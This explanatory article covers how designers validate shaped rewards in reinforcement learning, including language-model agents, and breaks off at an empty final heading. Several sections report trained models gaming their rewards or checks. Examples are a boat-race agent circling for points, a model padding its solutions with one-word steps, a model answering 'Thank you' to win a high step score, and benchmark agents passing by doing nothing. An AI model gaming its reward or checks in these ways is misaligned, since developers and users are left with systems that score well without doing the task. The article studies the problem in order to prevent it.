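# Validating a shaped reward against the true goal in reinforcement learning

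## Sparse success signals, shaped rewards and the true goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from a numerical reward that depends on what it does. The agent tries actions without being shown the right one at each step, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists strategy games, energy management and the navigation of stratospheric balloons among its uses. Since 2022 developers have also used it at scale to train large language models.

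In many tasks, designers can reliably check only whether the whole job came out right, and that feedback arrives once, at the end. They therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. These rewards are guesses about what leads to success, and they can be wrong. Validating a shaped reward means gathering evidence on whether training on it will produce what the designers wanted.

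### Policies, attempts and returns

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which takes the conversation so far as input and produces the next message or tool call (a request to outside software, such as a database query). An attempt is one complete run at a task, also called a "trajectory", "rollout" or "episode" in the literature. Attempts can be long. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair software, and one of their models averaged 83.7 turns per attempt.

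The return of an attempt is the sum of its rewards. Designers often discount later rewards, which means multiplying each by a power of a number γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward of 1 that arrives at step 84 adds about 0.43 to the return if γ = 0.99, and the full 1 if γ = 1. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, so success adds the same amount to the return however long the answer is. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many attempts.

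### Why a rare success teaches slowly

A sparse success signal is zero until the end of the attempt, then 1 for success or 0 for failure. Suppose an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and each training update uses a batch of 64 attempts at the same task. The chance that all 64 fail is 0.999⁶⁴, or about 0.94, so roughly 6% of batches contain a success and the rest have only zero rewards.

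When all 64 attempts earn a reward of zero, training has very little to learn from. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples a group of attempts at one task and gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the reward gives the update no direction. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. With success probability p and group size G, the chance of a group with both successes and failures is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, which is close to Gp when p is small (here, Gp is 0.064). The paper emphasizes that the problem comes from finite sampling, since a direction of improvement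 may well exist but 64 attempts are usually too few to find it.

The 6% of batches that contain a success are not much better, because nearly all of them contain only one. That success has an advantage of about 7.9, against −0.13 for each of the 63 failures, so it carries half of the total weight in the update. Anything irrelevant or accidental in that attempt is reinforced too, with no other successes to average it out. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows formally that the signal-to-noise ratio of a GRPO update rises with the number of successes.

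Liao and colleagues trained a model on 4,500 mathematics problems it had never solved in earlier training, with 32 attempts per problem. The model gained little from the success signal alone and lost accuracy as training went on, which they attributed to overfitting on the few problems it could solve. Hou and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on two kinds of long task, and the models improved by 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points. When they showed the models successful attempts before the same training, the results were 1.5 to 8.5 points higher.

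Some methods address sparse success signals without shaping the reward. Liao and colleagues put hints from a worked solution into the prompt during training and removed them at test time. Hou and colleagues had a stronger model insert a short correction into a failed attempt, then let the agent being trained finish the task. Both methods keep the success check as the only source of reward, so designers have no added reward to validate. However, they require a worked solution or a stronger model, and for many tasks neither is available.

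### Credit assignment

Even when an attempt succeeds, it is often unclear which actions mattered. This is called the credit assignment problem, and Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues define it as learning how an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Much of the difficulty is in distinguishing good decisions from lucky ones.

Longer attempts make the problem worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, reports that agents' attempts run from 10 to more than 100 turns. When the final outcome is the only signal, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) adds that evaluations also still focus on final success, so they mostly don't measure the quality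 of intermediate decisions.

Intermediate rewards help because they arrive soon after the actions that earned them. They also distinguish between failed attempts. An attempt that got halfway can score higher than one that got nowhere, so sixty-four failures that would all have scored zero can receive different scores.

Some methods derive these rewards from final outcomes. *TRACE* (2026) estimates the value of an attempt at each tool call and credits the call with the change in that estimate, while keeping training anchored to the final check. Its training curves rise earlier and converge faster than those of training on the outcome alone. When rewards are shaped by hand, a designer instead writes down what progress should look like and assigns points to it. These points do not estimate which actions were responsible for the outcome, so Zhang treats shaping as related to credit assignment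 rather than as a form of it. Zhang also gives a small proof that a designer cannot always tell from a transcript whether an action helped or hurt, because the outcome may depend on something the log omits.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tradeoff between sparse and dense rewards. Sparse rewards are easy to state but hard to learn from, while dense rewards make credit assignment easier but are easier to get wrong. Potential-based shaping, one form of dense reward, provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but points that a designer adds by intuition generally carry no such guarantee. Each added term also gives the policy another way to score without succeeding, which creates an opportunity for reward hacking.

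### The goal, the check and the points

In an invented example, a retailer trains a language-model agent to handle refund requests. The true goal is to solve each customer's problem at acceptable cost. Nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the agent has achieved this, so the retailer measures whether the customer makes contact again within 30 days and the net cost of the case. These measures are imperfect. For example, a problem is counted as solved when the customer gives up and never writes again.

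Thirty days is too long to wait for feedback on every training attempt, and if the customers in training are simulated, there is no later behavior to observe. So the retailer uses a success check in which software compares the order database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. The untrained agent rarely passes, so the designers add points for looking up the order, citing the refund policy and closing politely, on top of the reward for passing the check.

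| Layer | In the refund example | When the retailer has it |
|---|---|---|
| True goal | Problem solved at acceptable cost | Never directly; the measure is repeat contact within 30 days and net cost |
| Success check | Correct final database state | At the end of the conversation |
| Shaped reward | Points for lookup, policy citation and polite close, plus the reward for passing | During the conversation |

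A designer who finds that the points track the database check may call the reward validated, although nobody has yet compared the check with the goal. Even if the points agree well with the check and the check agrees well with the goal, the points may be uncorrelated with what the retailer wants. For example, if both of those correlations are 0.7, the correlation between the points and the goal can be anywhere from about −0.02 to 1.

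### Where the check misses the goal

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores agents with a check much like the refund check. It simulates customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer, then compares the database at the end of each conversation with an annotated goal state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this comparison "deterministic ground truth", but being deterministic doesn't guarantee that it measures the true goal.

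It is more doubtful whether checking the final database measures the true goal. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, report that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is then the unchanged one, so an agent that returns only empty responses passes. On the airline tasks, that agent beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Zhu and colleagues use the term "outcome validity" for the requirement that a positive result should mean the task truly succeeded. In the refund example, an agent that stays silent when a customer asks for a refund outside the policy leaves the database correct but the customer without an answer.

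An agent can also handle a conversation badly and still leave the database correct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench and had a language model audit the transcripts for broken rules, misstated policy, invented data and neglected requests. Between 27% and 78% of the passes, depending on the model and the domain, contained at least one such fault. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 passed 68% of the time and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%, but counting only passes without faults, the figures were 16% and 27%. That reversal matters more for training than the size of the drop, because a check that missed faults equally often across policies would still rank them correctly. The audit seems fairly reliable, since the three authors read all 131 airline passes it had marked as faulty and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They also found cases where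 the check failed an agent for using a legitimate solution that the task's author had overlooked.

Breaking a rule does not always harm the customer, however. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found procedural violations in 48 of 58 attempts with a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. But one violation it counts is writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which occurred in 128 of 140 attempts and which most customers would never notice. An arithmetic error in a refund, which Cao and colleagues found in attempts that Mistral-Large-3 passed, is far more likely to make a customer get in touch again. All these studies used simulated customers, so nobody knows how many of the faulty passes would have led to a second contact.

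### Where the points miss the check

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the refund example. They trained agents on τ-bench's airline tasks with points that most designers would find reasonable: 1.0 for exactly the expected tool call, 0.3 for a lookup that changes nothing, and 0.1 for other changes to the database. Their larger model passed 58% of test runs before training. Training on the success signal alone raised this to 68%, while training with the points lowered it to 54%.

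They then examined 5,952 attempts and found lookups about equally common in those that passed (50.1%) and those that failed (50.0%). An agent usually has to look up a reservation before changing it, but the lookup doesn't indicate whether the change will be right, so the points for lookups carried no information about success.

The reward points explain only part of the 14-percentage-point gap. The two runs also used different learning rates (the size of each training step), and Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the gap to that difference. When they set the lookup reward to zero and penalised unneeded changes to the database, the model reached 69.5%. The test has 50 tasks, each run four times, so each figure has a sampling error of at least three percentage points, and this result is indistinguishable from the 68% reached without any reward points. The study shows that a reward point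 that looks sensible can be useless for predicting whether an attempt passes the check, and that a count over recorded attempts can reveal this.

The refund agent could go wrong at either step. In one attempt, it looks up the order, cites the policy and closes politely, but refuses a refund that the customer was owed. It earns every point but leaves the database in the wrong state. In a second attempt, it does all three things and issues the correct refund, but promises the money by tomorrow when the bank needs ten days. It earns every point and passes the check, but the customer contacts the retailer again within the week. In a third, it looks up the order and refunds the right amount in two curt lines. This attempt earns the fewest points, but it is the only one of the three that gives the retailer what it wanted.

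A large reward for passing the check would not protect the retailer early on. If the agent starts at one success in 1,000, about 94% of its batches contain no success, and the attempts in those batches differ only in their points. Early training is therefore guided by the points alone, and they determine what kind of agent eventually starts passing the check. The retailer needs evidence to justify training on them.

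## How a shaped reward comes to be gamed

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy through behavior that does badly on the true goal. One formal definition also requires a result worse than the starting policy's. A proxy is any signal that designers optimize or measure in place of the goal, so the points in a shaped reward are proxies. The known ways of gaming them come from a few design mistakes. Each mistake has a repair, but the repairs have drawbacks, and the one that looks safest removes much of the reason for shaping.

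### Bonuses an agent can collect again and again

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a target. At first they rewarded the agent for moving toward the target but did not penalize it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start.

Suppose, for example, that the target is 1,000 meters away and the agent earns one point for each meter the bicycle gets closer. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 meters earns about 60 points per lap, because the bicycle gets 60 meters closer on one half of the lap and there is no penalty for moving away on the other half. After 17 laps, the circling agent has more points than one that rode straight to the target, and it can keep earning more.

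OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016) describes the best-known case, a boat race in the video game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Their agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% higher than human players, according to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025).

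DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. In OpenAI's account, though, the agent's only reward was the game's score, which did not directly reward progress around the course. The designers therefore needed to add a reward for finishing as well as allow only one hit per target. The hit limit alone would have stopped the circling but given the agent no particular reason to cross the finish line.

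Designers can fix the bicycle example by penalizing the agent for moving away from the goal at the same rate as they reward it for moving closer, so the bonuses and penalties around any closed loop add up to zero. Potential-based shaping generalizes this idea and comes with a proof that agents cannot gain reward by collecting the same bonuses repeatedly. It requires a measure of progress at every moment, though, and a crude one can slow learning. Straight-line distance, for example, penalizes an agent that has to ride around a lake.

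Another fix is to give each bonus only once per attempt. That would work for the refund agent's order lookup, but someone has to decide what counts as the same event. An agent that looks up five different orders may be doing so only to collect bonuses, or it may be helping a customer who has five orders.

### Step scores that add up

Language models solve mathematics problems in written steps. Developers can train a second model, called a process reward model, to judge whether each step is correct, and use its scores as rewards. Standard reinforcement learning adds up these scores, which has caused much of the reward gaming.

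*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of such a reward on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Every version included a reward for a correct final answer. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the test problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems.

| Added to the reward for a correct answer | Accuracy on MATH after training |
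|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.6% |
| One learned score for the whole solution | 30.6% |
| Step scores, summed | 11.2% |
| Step scores, clipped | 30.3% |
| Step scores, differenced | 30.7% |
| Step scores, clipped and differenced | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is the result after the first of five passes through the training data, and the model got worse after that. It had learned to pad its solutions. On a question about a number sequence, it wrote a few sensible steps that scored above 0.9, then added steps of a single word or an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Every extra step added to the total, so the return reached 146.

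Gao and colleagues also reproduced the problem without any training. They took correct solutions, added nonsense steps or repeated an existing step, and compared the returns before and after. The padded versions earned much higher returns. A fixed penalty per step did not prevent this, and dividing by length failed when they repeated the last sentence often enough. Designers can easily run this test on any summed reward before training on it, but it only finds the kinds of padding they think to try.

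Two repairs limit the total that step scores can reach. One of them, clipping, replaces each score s with min(s − η, 0), where η is a threshold that the designer picks. A step that scores above η gets zero and a step that scores below it gets a negative reward, so adding unnecessary steps can never raise the total. However, the reward no longer distinguishes between good steps, and the designer has another number to tune. Because a clipped reward is never positive, it also gives the model some incentive to write fewer steps than it needs.

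Differencing gives each step its score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets zero because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. With scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 followed by a final step, the rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, and the total equals that score regardless of the number of steps. Similarly, the rewards from any later step before the last add up to that step's score. The method therefore removes the benefit of padding a solution with extra steps, but a step that looks good without helping to solve the problem still gets credit for its full score, and only the reward for a correct answer can correct that.

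The repairs mostly prevented harm. On this model, clipping and differencing together beat the correct-answer reward by less than one percentage point, a small gain for the work of building and running a process reward model. But Gao and colleagues found gains on nearly all the larger and more specialized models they tried.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that summing the scores is the main cause of hacking. The scores in their experiments could be negative, so padding was not the only danger. Suppose a model writes three planning steps that each score 0.5, followed by an incorrect calculation that scores −0.6. Summing the scores from each step onward gives 0.9, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.6. Training then makes the opening plans more likely and the calculation less likely, and over time the model learns to plan without solving anything.

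The alternative, min-form credit, sets the return to the lowest score in the solution for every step up to and including the one with that score, and to zero for any later steps. In the example, all four steps get −0.6. The implementation multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with T = 0.1, so nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. The rest of the training code stays the same.

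With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. Training with min-form credit was stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as training on correct answers alone in about 30% as many steps.

However, min-form credit only delayed the hacking. In the example above, a response that stops after the planning steps has a lowest score of 0.5, which is still better than trying and failing. At about step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to produce replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it reads from left to right, so its scores can't depend on whether anything follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on step scores.

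A variant of the method failed in another way because it compared each step with the average step score of other responses. This penalized responses with more steps, and the model ended up writing a single enormous step. A fix for padding can therefore reward using too few steps.

When Cheng and colleagues added an answer check for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems, the collapse at step 270 did not occur. On their main model, this mixture averaged 53.3 across five benchmarks, against 48.3 for training with answer checks on every problem. Nearly all of that gap comes from one benchmark, AMC23, and on the other four the averages differ by only 0.6 points. The gains on two other base models were 3.8 and 2.7 points and did not depend on AMC23. The mixture requires trusted answers for a tenth of the problems, and an equally trustworthy check may not exist for other systems, such as refund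 agents.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, either for steps or for whole answers, because it found them vulnerable to hacking in large-scale training and because retraining them takes substantial computing resources. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project's failed attempts, adds that the developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also wrote that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". That claim fits Cheng and colleagues' runs on step scores alone, but it is stronger than their overall evidence supports, because their mixed runs remained stable in the main experiments.

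### Paying for activity that usually goes with success

In a very small, unreviewed course project, two Stanford students rewarded a coding agent for running tests, which seems reasonable because good programmers run them. They trained a controller with about 7,000 parameters to repair faulty Python programs. The controller chose between eight actions, such as editing the code, running the tests, writing a new test or stopping, and an existing language model wrote all the code. Each attempt lasted at most 20 steps and earned 1 point if the controller chose to stop while the visible tests passed.

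The students compared this sparse reward with two others. One subtracted a small cost for computation at the end of the attempt. The other added eight dense terms to the sparse reward:

- 0.02 points for the first test run after an edit
- 0.05 for each failing test that the agent fixed
- 0.05 for a valid new test, and 0.10 if a new test caught a bug
- penalties of 0.05 for stopping without testing and for syntax errors
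- penalties of 0.02 for repeating an action and for writing redundant tests

Five controllers were trained on each reward and tested on 29 problems. The pass rate was 74% with the sparse reward and 78% with the reward that included a cost term. All five controllers trained on the dense terms scored zero, while choosing actions at random gave 48%.

The controllers trained on the dense terms ran tests on 31% of steps and chose to stop on 4%, compared with 8% and 19% for those trained on the cost term. Their average attempt grew from 5.2 steps to 14.5. Four of the five had reached pass rates of 80% to 90% early in training before they collapsed. The collapse happened even though the students had already restricted the bonus for running tests to the first run after each edit.

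The students call this reward hacking, and the longer attempts fit that description, but the bonus for running tests cannot explain it alone. Controllers averaged 14.5 steps per attempt and ran tests on 31% of them, or about 4.5 times, which could earn at most 0.09 points. New tests were worth up to 0.15 each, so seven or eight of them could match the reward for success. Even then, the highest-scoring plan would have been to collect bonuses for 19 steps and stop with working code on the last step. The controllers did not find this plan, so part of the failure was probably poor learning in a tiny model with little training. The pass rate of exactly zero may also be due more to controllers never stopping than to the quality of the code. The project tried only one set of dense terms and did not test each term separately, so it is best read as an illustration.

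The underlying mistake is common, and the refund agent's points for lookups have the same flaw. Running tests correlates with success among agents that are trying to fix the program. Once running tests earns reward, agents can run more of them without fixing anything.

The usual repair is gating, which means counting the dense points only when the attempt succeeds. If D is the dense score, between 0 and 1, a gated reward can take the form

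R = (1 − λ) + λD for a success, and R = 0 for a failure,

where λ sets how much the dense score matters. For any λ below 1, every success outranks every failure, so activity without success earns nothing. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a method called Posterior-GRPO that gates rewards for reasoning in this way, depending on what happens when the code runs.

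Another unreviewed student project from Stanford compared gated and ungated step scores, assigned by a language model, on difficult mathematics problems. Training on correct answers alone gave 52% accuracy, an equal mix of correct answers and step scores gave 50%, and the same mix with gating gave 59%. The result is in the expected direction, but the differences are small and come from student work.

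More importantly, about half of the answers in that project were correct. Gating does little harm there because most batches contain successes to compare. In most of the refund agent's early batches, every attempt fails, so gating would set every point to zero and make the retailer's signal sparse again. Gating is much more useful for choosing between ways of succeeding than for finding a first success. Any fault in the check also carries over to the gated reward, so the refund agent that promises the money too early would still collect every point.

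### Bonuses that outweigh success

Designers can get the weights wrong even when each bonus looks small. Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and each step score a weight of 1. A step could score at most 1, so success was worth at least five times as much as any single step. The padded solution still reached a return of 146, because the model controlled the number of steps and their combined scores could exceed the reward for success.

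Keeping the total below the reward for success is not always enough either. An agent can often collect bonuses with certainty, while success is uncertain. Let R be the reward for success and p the chance of succeeding when the agent makes a real attempt. Let B_try be the points it collects along the way in a real attempt, and B_farm the points it could collect by ignoring the task. A real attempt has the higher expected return only if

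pR + B_try > B_farm, or equivalently R > (B_farm − B_try) / p.

Suppose ignoring the task earns 0.3 more points than attempting it, before counting R, the reward for success. For attempting the task to earn more, R must exceed 0.6 if the agent succeeds half the time, and 300 if it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A weight on success that is safe for a competent agent may therefore be far too low for a beginner, the kind of agent shaping is supposed to help.

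Raising R to 300 makes the returns extremely variable when successes are rare. Shrinking the bonuses may not help, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. When every attempt in a group fails, bonuses of 0.01 and 0.02 have the same effect as bonuses of 1 and 2. Capping the total bonus prevents unlimited farming, but it has no effect on a group of failed attempts that are all below the cap.

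Another option is to use a risky reward only briefly. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a final training stage of 1,700 steps that used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400, because the developers had found that longer use could lead to hacking. However, this gives the model less time to learn what the reward is meant to teach.

Sometimes designers accept a loss on the main measure. The same developers also rewarded the model for writing in one language, based on the share of words in the target language. This reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but they kept it because people found the output easier to read. This is reasonable when readability is part of the true goal. The refund retailer might similarly accept slightly fewer correct refunds in exchange for more polite conversations, provided it knows the size of the loss.

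### Whether dense rewards are to blame

These cases could suggest that dense rewards are easier to game than sparse ones. But people typically expect that rewarding the process will leave a model less room to hack, according to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026).

A good argument for this view is that a check on the final answer cannot detect how the model arrived at it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, counts correct answers reached through incorrect logic as a common form of hacking, and a reward can catch these only if it is based on the steps as well. But the survey also lists needless steps, too few steps and reasoning that never solves the problem, and it names biased credit assignment as one cause. This adds little independent evidence, since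 the list draws on the work of Gao, Cheng and their colleagues. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* instead traces hacking mainly to the difficulty of designing an accurate reward, which applies to both dense and sparse rewards.

Models also game sparse checks. In one run by Cheng and colleagues, training went well until step 361, when the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer check marked as correct. By step 365 its accuracy had collapsed. They tried giving such solutions a reward of zero, but the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed. Although the mistaken credit came from the answer check, the run isn't a clean test of a sparse reward because it also included step scores at double their usual weight. Some τ-bench airline tasks have a similar weakness, because an agent can pass them by doing nothing.

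Wong and colleagues trained a model on coding problems with a loophole and found no significant difference between dense and sparse test rewards in when hacking became established. Partial credit for tests has a fixed maximum, so a model can't increase it indefinitely by adding steps, although partial credit can still stall learning. The null result is therefore weak evidence about bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly.

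The experiments by Gao and colleagues show that density alone cannot explain the collapse. All their step-score rewards were dense and came from the same kind of process reward model, but the results ranged from 11.2% to 31.4% depending on how they combined the scores. Summing the scores failed because the model could keep raising its return without getting closer to an answer. The versions that prevented this did about as well as the sparse reward or slightly better.

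## Shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot change which policies are best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A state is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next. For the refund agent, it is the conversation so far plus the contents of the order database. Moving from state s to the next state s′ then earns an added reward of

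F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever potentials the designer chooses, a policy is best under the original reward plus F exactly when it is best under the original reward alone. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace a similar result to work by Porteus in 1975.

### Why the added rewards cancel

Take an attempt of three steps that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Discounting multiplies the second added reward by γ and the third by γ², so they contribute:

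- First step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the result for an attempt of N steps with an original return of G:

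shaped return = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The middle term shrinks to zero if the attempt never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The only difference left is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the attempt starts, so every policy's expected return from that start shifts by the same amount.

Potential-based shaping also keeps near-optimal policies near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in lecture slides on the 1999 paper. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 0.05 short under the original one. This is useful because training rarely finds the exact optimum. It is also why some methods for comparing two rewards ignore potential-based terms.

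### A loop between two states

Suppose an agent can move back and forth between state A, with a potential of 0, and state B, with a potential of 1, and γ is 0.9. Moving from A to B earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip earns a total of 0.

| Added reward | A to B | B to A | Value of one lap from A |
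|---|---|---|---|
| One-way bonus | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in potential, without γ | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Potential-based | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |

The one-way bonus has the same flaw as the reward that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles. An agent can collect the bonus on every lap, and even with discounting, endless laps are worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. The agent will prefer them to any goal worth less.

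Many designers would write a progress reward as in the middle row of the table, which still gives a reward of 0.1 for the first lap. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on robot manipulation, rejects raw increments of this kind because they can misalign the learned policy with the task, and uses the discounted form instead. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its LLM-written rewards do not enforce the discount correction, so they are not guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. The γ in the added reward must also match the one used in training. When both are 1, as in nearly all language-model training, the last two rows of the table are identical.

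A single loop can earn a positive shaping reward even when the shaping has the correct form. Designers often set the potential to minus the remaining distance, which makes most potentials negative. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that waits in a state with a potential of −1 earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 at every step. Waiting forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which the agent would earn immediately by moving straight to a goal with a potential of 0. The agent therefore gains nothing by waiting, but a designer has to add up the rewards over the whole attempt to see this.

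### The sense in which the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that, for any added reward without this form, there is some task in which it can make a worse policy look best. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe, but it doesn't help guide the agent.) Their proof relied on an assumption about how actions can lead from one state to another. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) strengthened the result in *Calculus on MDPs* by weakening the conditions.

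The converse is about shaping that must be safe in every task. In a particular task, other additions may be harmless. For example, a fixed bonus for an event that happens exactly once in every attempt, at the same step, raises all returns equally. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) uses this extra freedom in a shaping method. A shaping reward that is not potential-based may therefore be safe, but the designer needs a separate argument to show that it is.

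### Where the attempt ends

Most training episodes end after a finite number of steps, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the first ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

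The remedy is to treat the potential as zero in whatever state an attempt ends. This includes attempts cut off by a time limit, which cause the same kind of bias, according to *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024). Setting the last added reward to zero, as Grześ once proposed, is not enough, because the potential of the second-to-last state then stays in the sum. If γ is 1, the standard proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.

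Suppose the retailer sets the potential to 0.2 once the refund agent has looked up the right order, with γ at 1. The agent gains 0.2 points for the lookup and loses them when the conversation ends, so the lookup raises its total reward only if it helps the agent pass the database check. A one-time bonus that the agent keeps would also prevent it from collecting the points repeatedly, but an attempt with the lookup could still score higher than an otherwise equal attempt without it.

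*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that if the only original reward is for reaching the goal, taking the points back gives all attempts that miss it the same shaped return. Sixty-four failed refund conversations would again have identical totals, however far each one got. The paper's method leaves the final potentials nonzero so that failed attempts can have different returns, but this gives up the guarantee that the best behaviour stays unchanged. Shaping that keeps the guarantee can help only by changing when rewards arrive within an attempt.

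### Potentials as starting guesses

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows what this timing does in a classic family of algorithms. These algorithms store Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state. After each step, Q-learning adjusts the estimate by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

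where r is the reward for the step and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

Wiewiora compared a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that learns without them but whose initial Q-values in each state s are higher by Φ(s). The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enter the first learner's error through the reward and the second's through the Q-values, so the same experience produces the same updates in both. Their Q-values therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. If the learners choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as nearly all do, they behave identically.

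In these algorithms, a fixed potential is a starting guess about how valuable each state is, which the agent gradually corrects through experience. A perfect guess would leave very little to learn. Ng and colleagues tried a rough one in a grid world where each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They set the potential to minus the estimated number of steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, where the agent had to collect flags in order, the potential also depended on how many it had collected. They report that shaping substantially reduced learning time.

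A potential that misjudges states can slow learning. If it rates a dead end at 0.8, the agent earns points for entering and loses them only when the attempt ends. Until the agent's estimates reflect that later loss, the dead end looks attractive. Wiewiora also warns that when initial values are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that how well an agent could use one on a 25 × 25 grid depended on its initial Q-values.

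Designers may also want to revise the potentials during training, for example as they learn which states lead to success. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if each state counts at its potential when the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

Here t and t′ are the arrival times. The intermediate terms still cancel, because each state contributes the same number when the agent enters it and when it leaves. Even potentials that change at random and never settle leave the best policy unchanged. But Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because an initial table cannot include later changes to the potential.

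Showing that changing potentials preserve the best policy does not show that they help. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews this work and finds that the theory is established on when shaping preserves the best policy, but much more limited on when it makes a task easier. It is also unresolved how fast a designer can revise the potentials without destabilizing the learner.

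### What group normalization does to the guarantee

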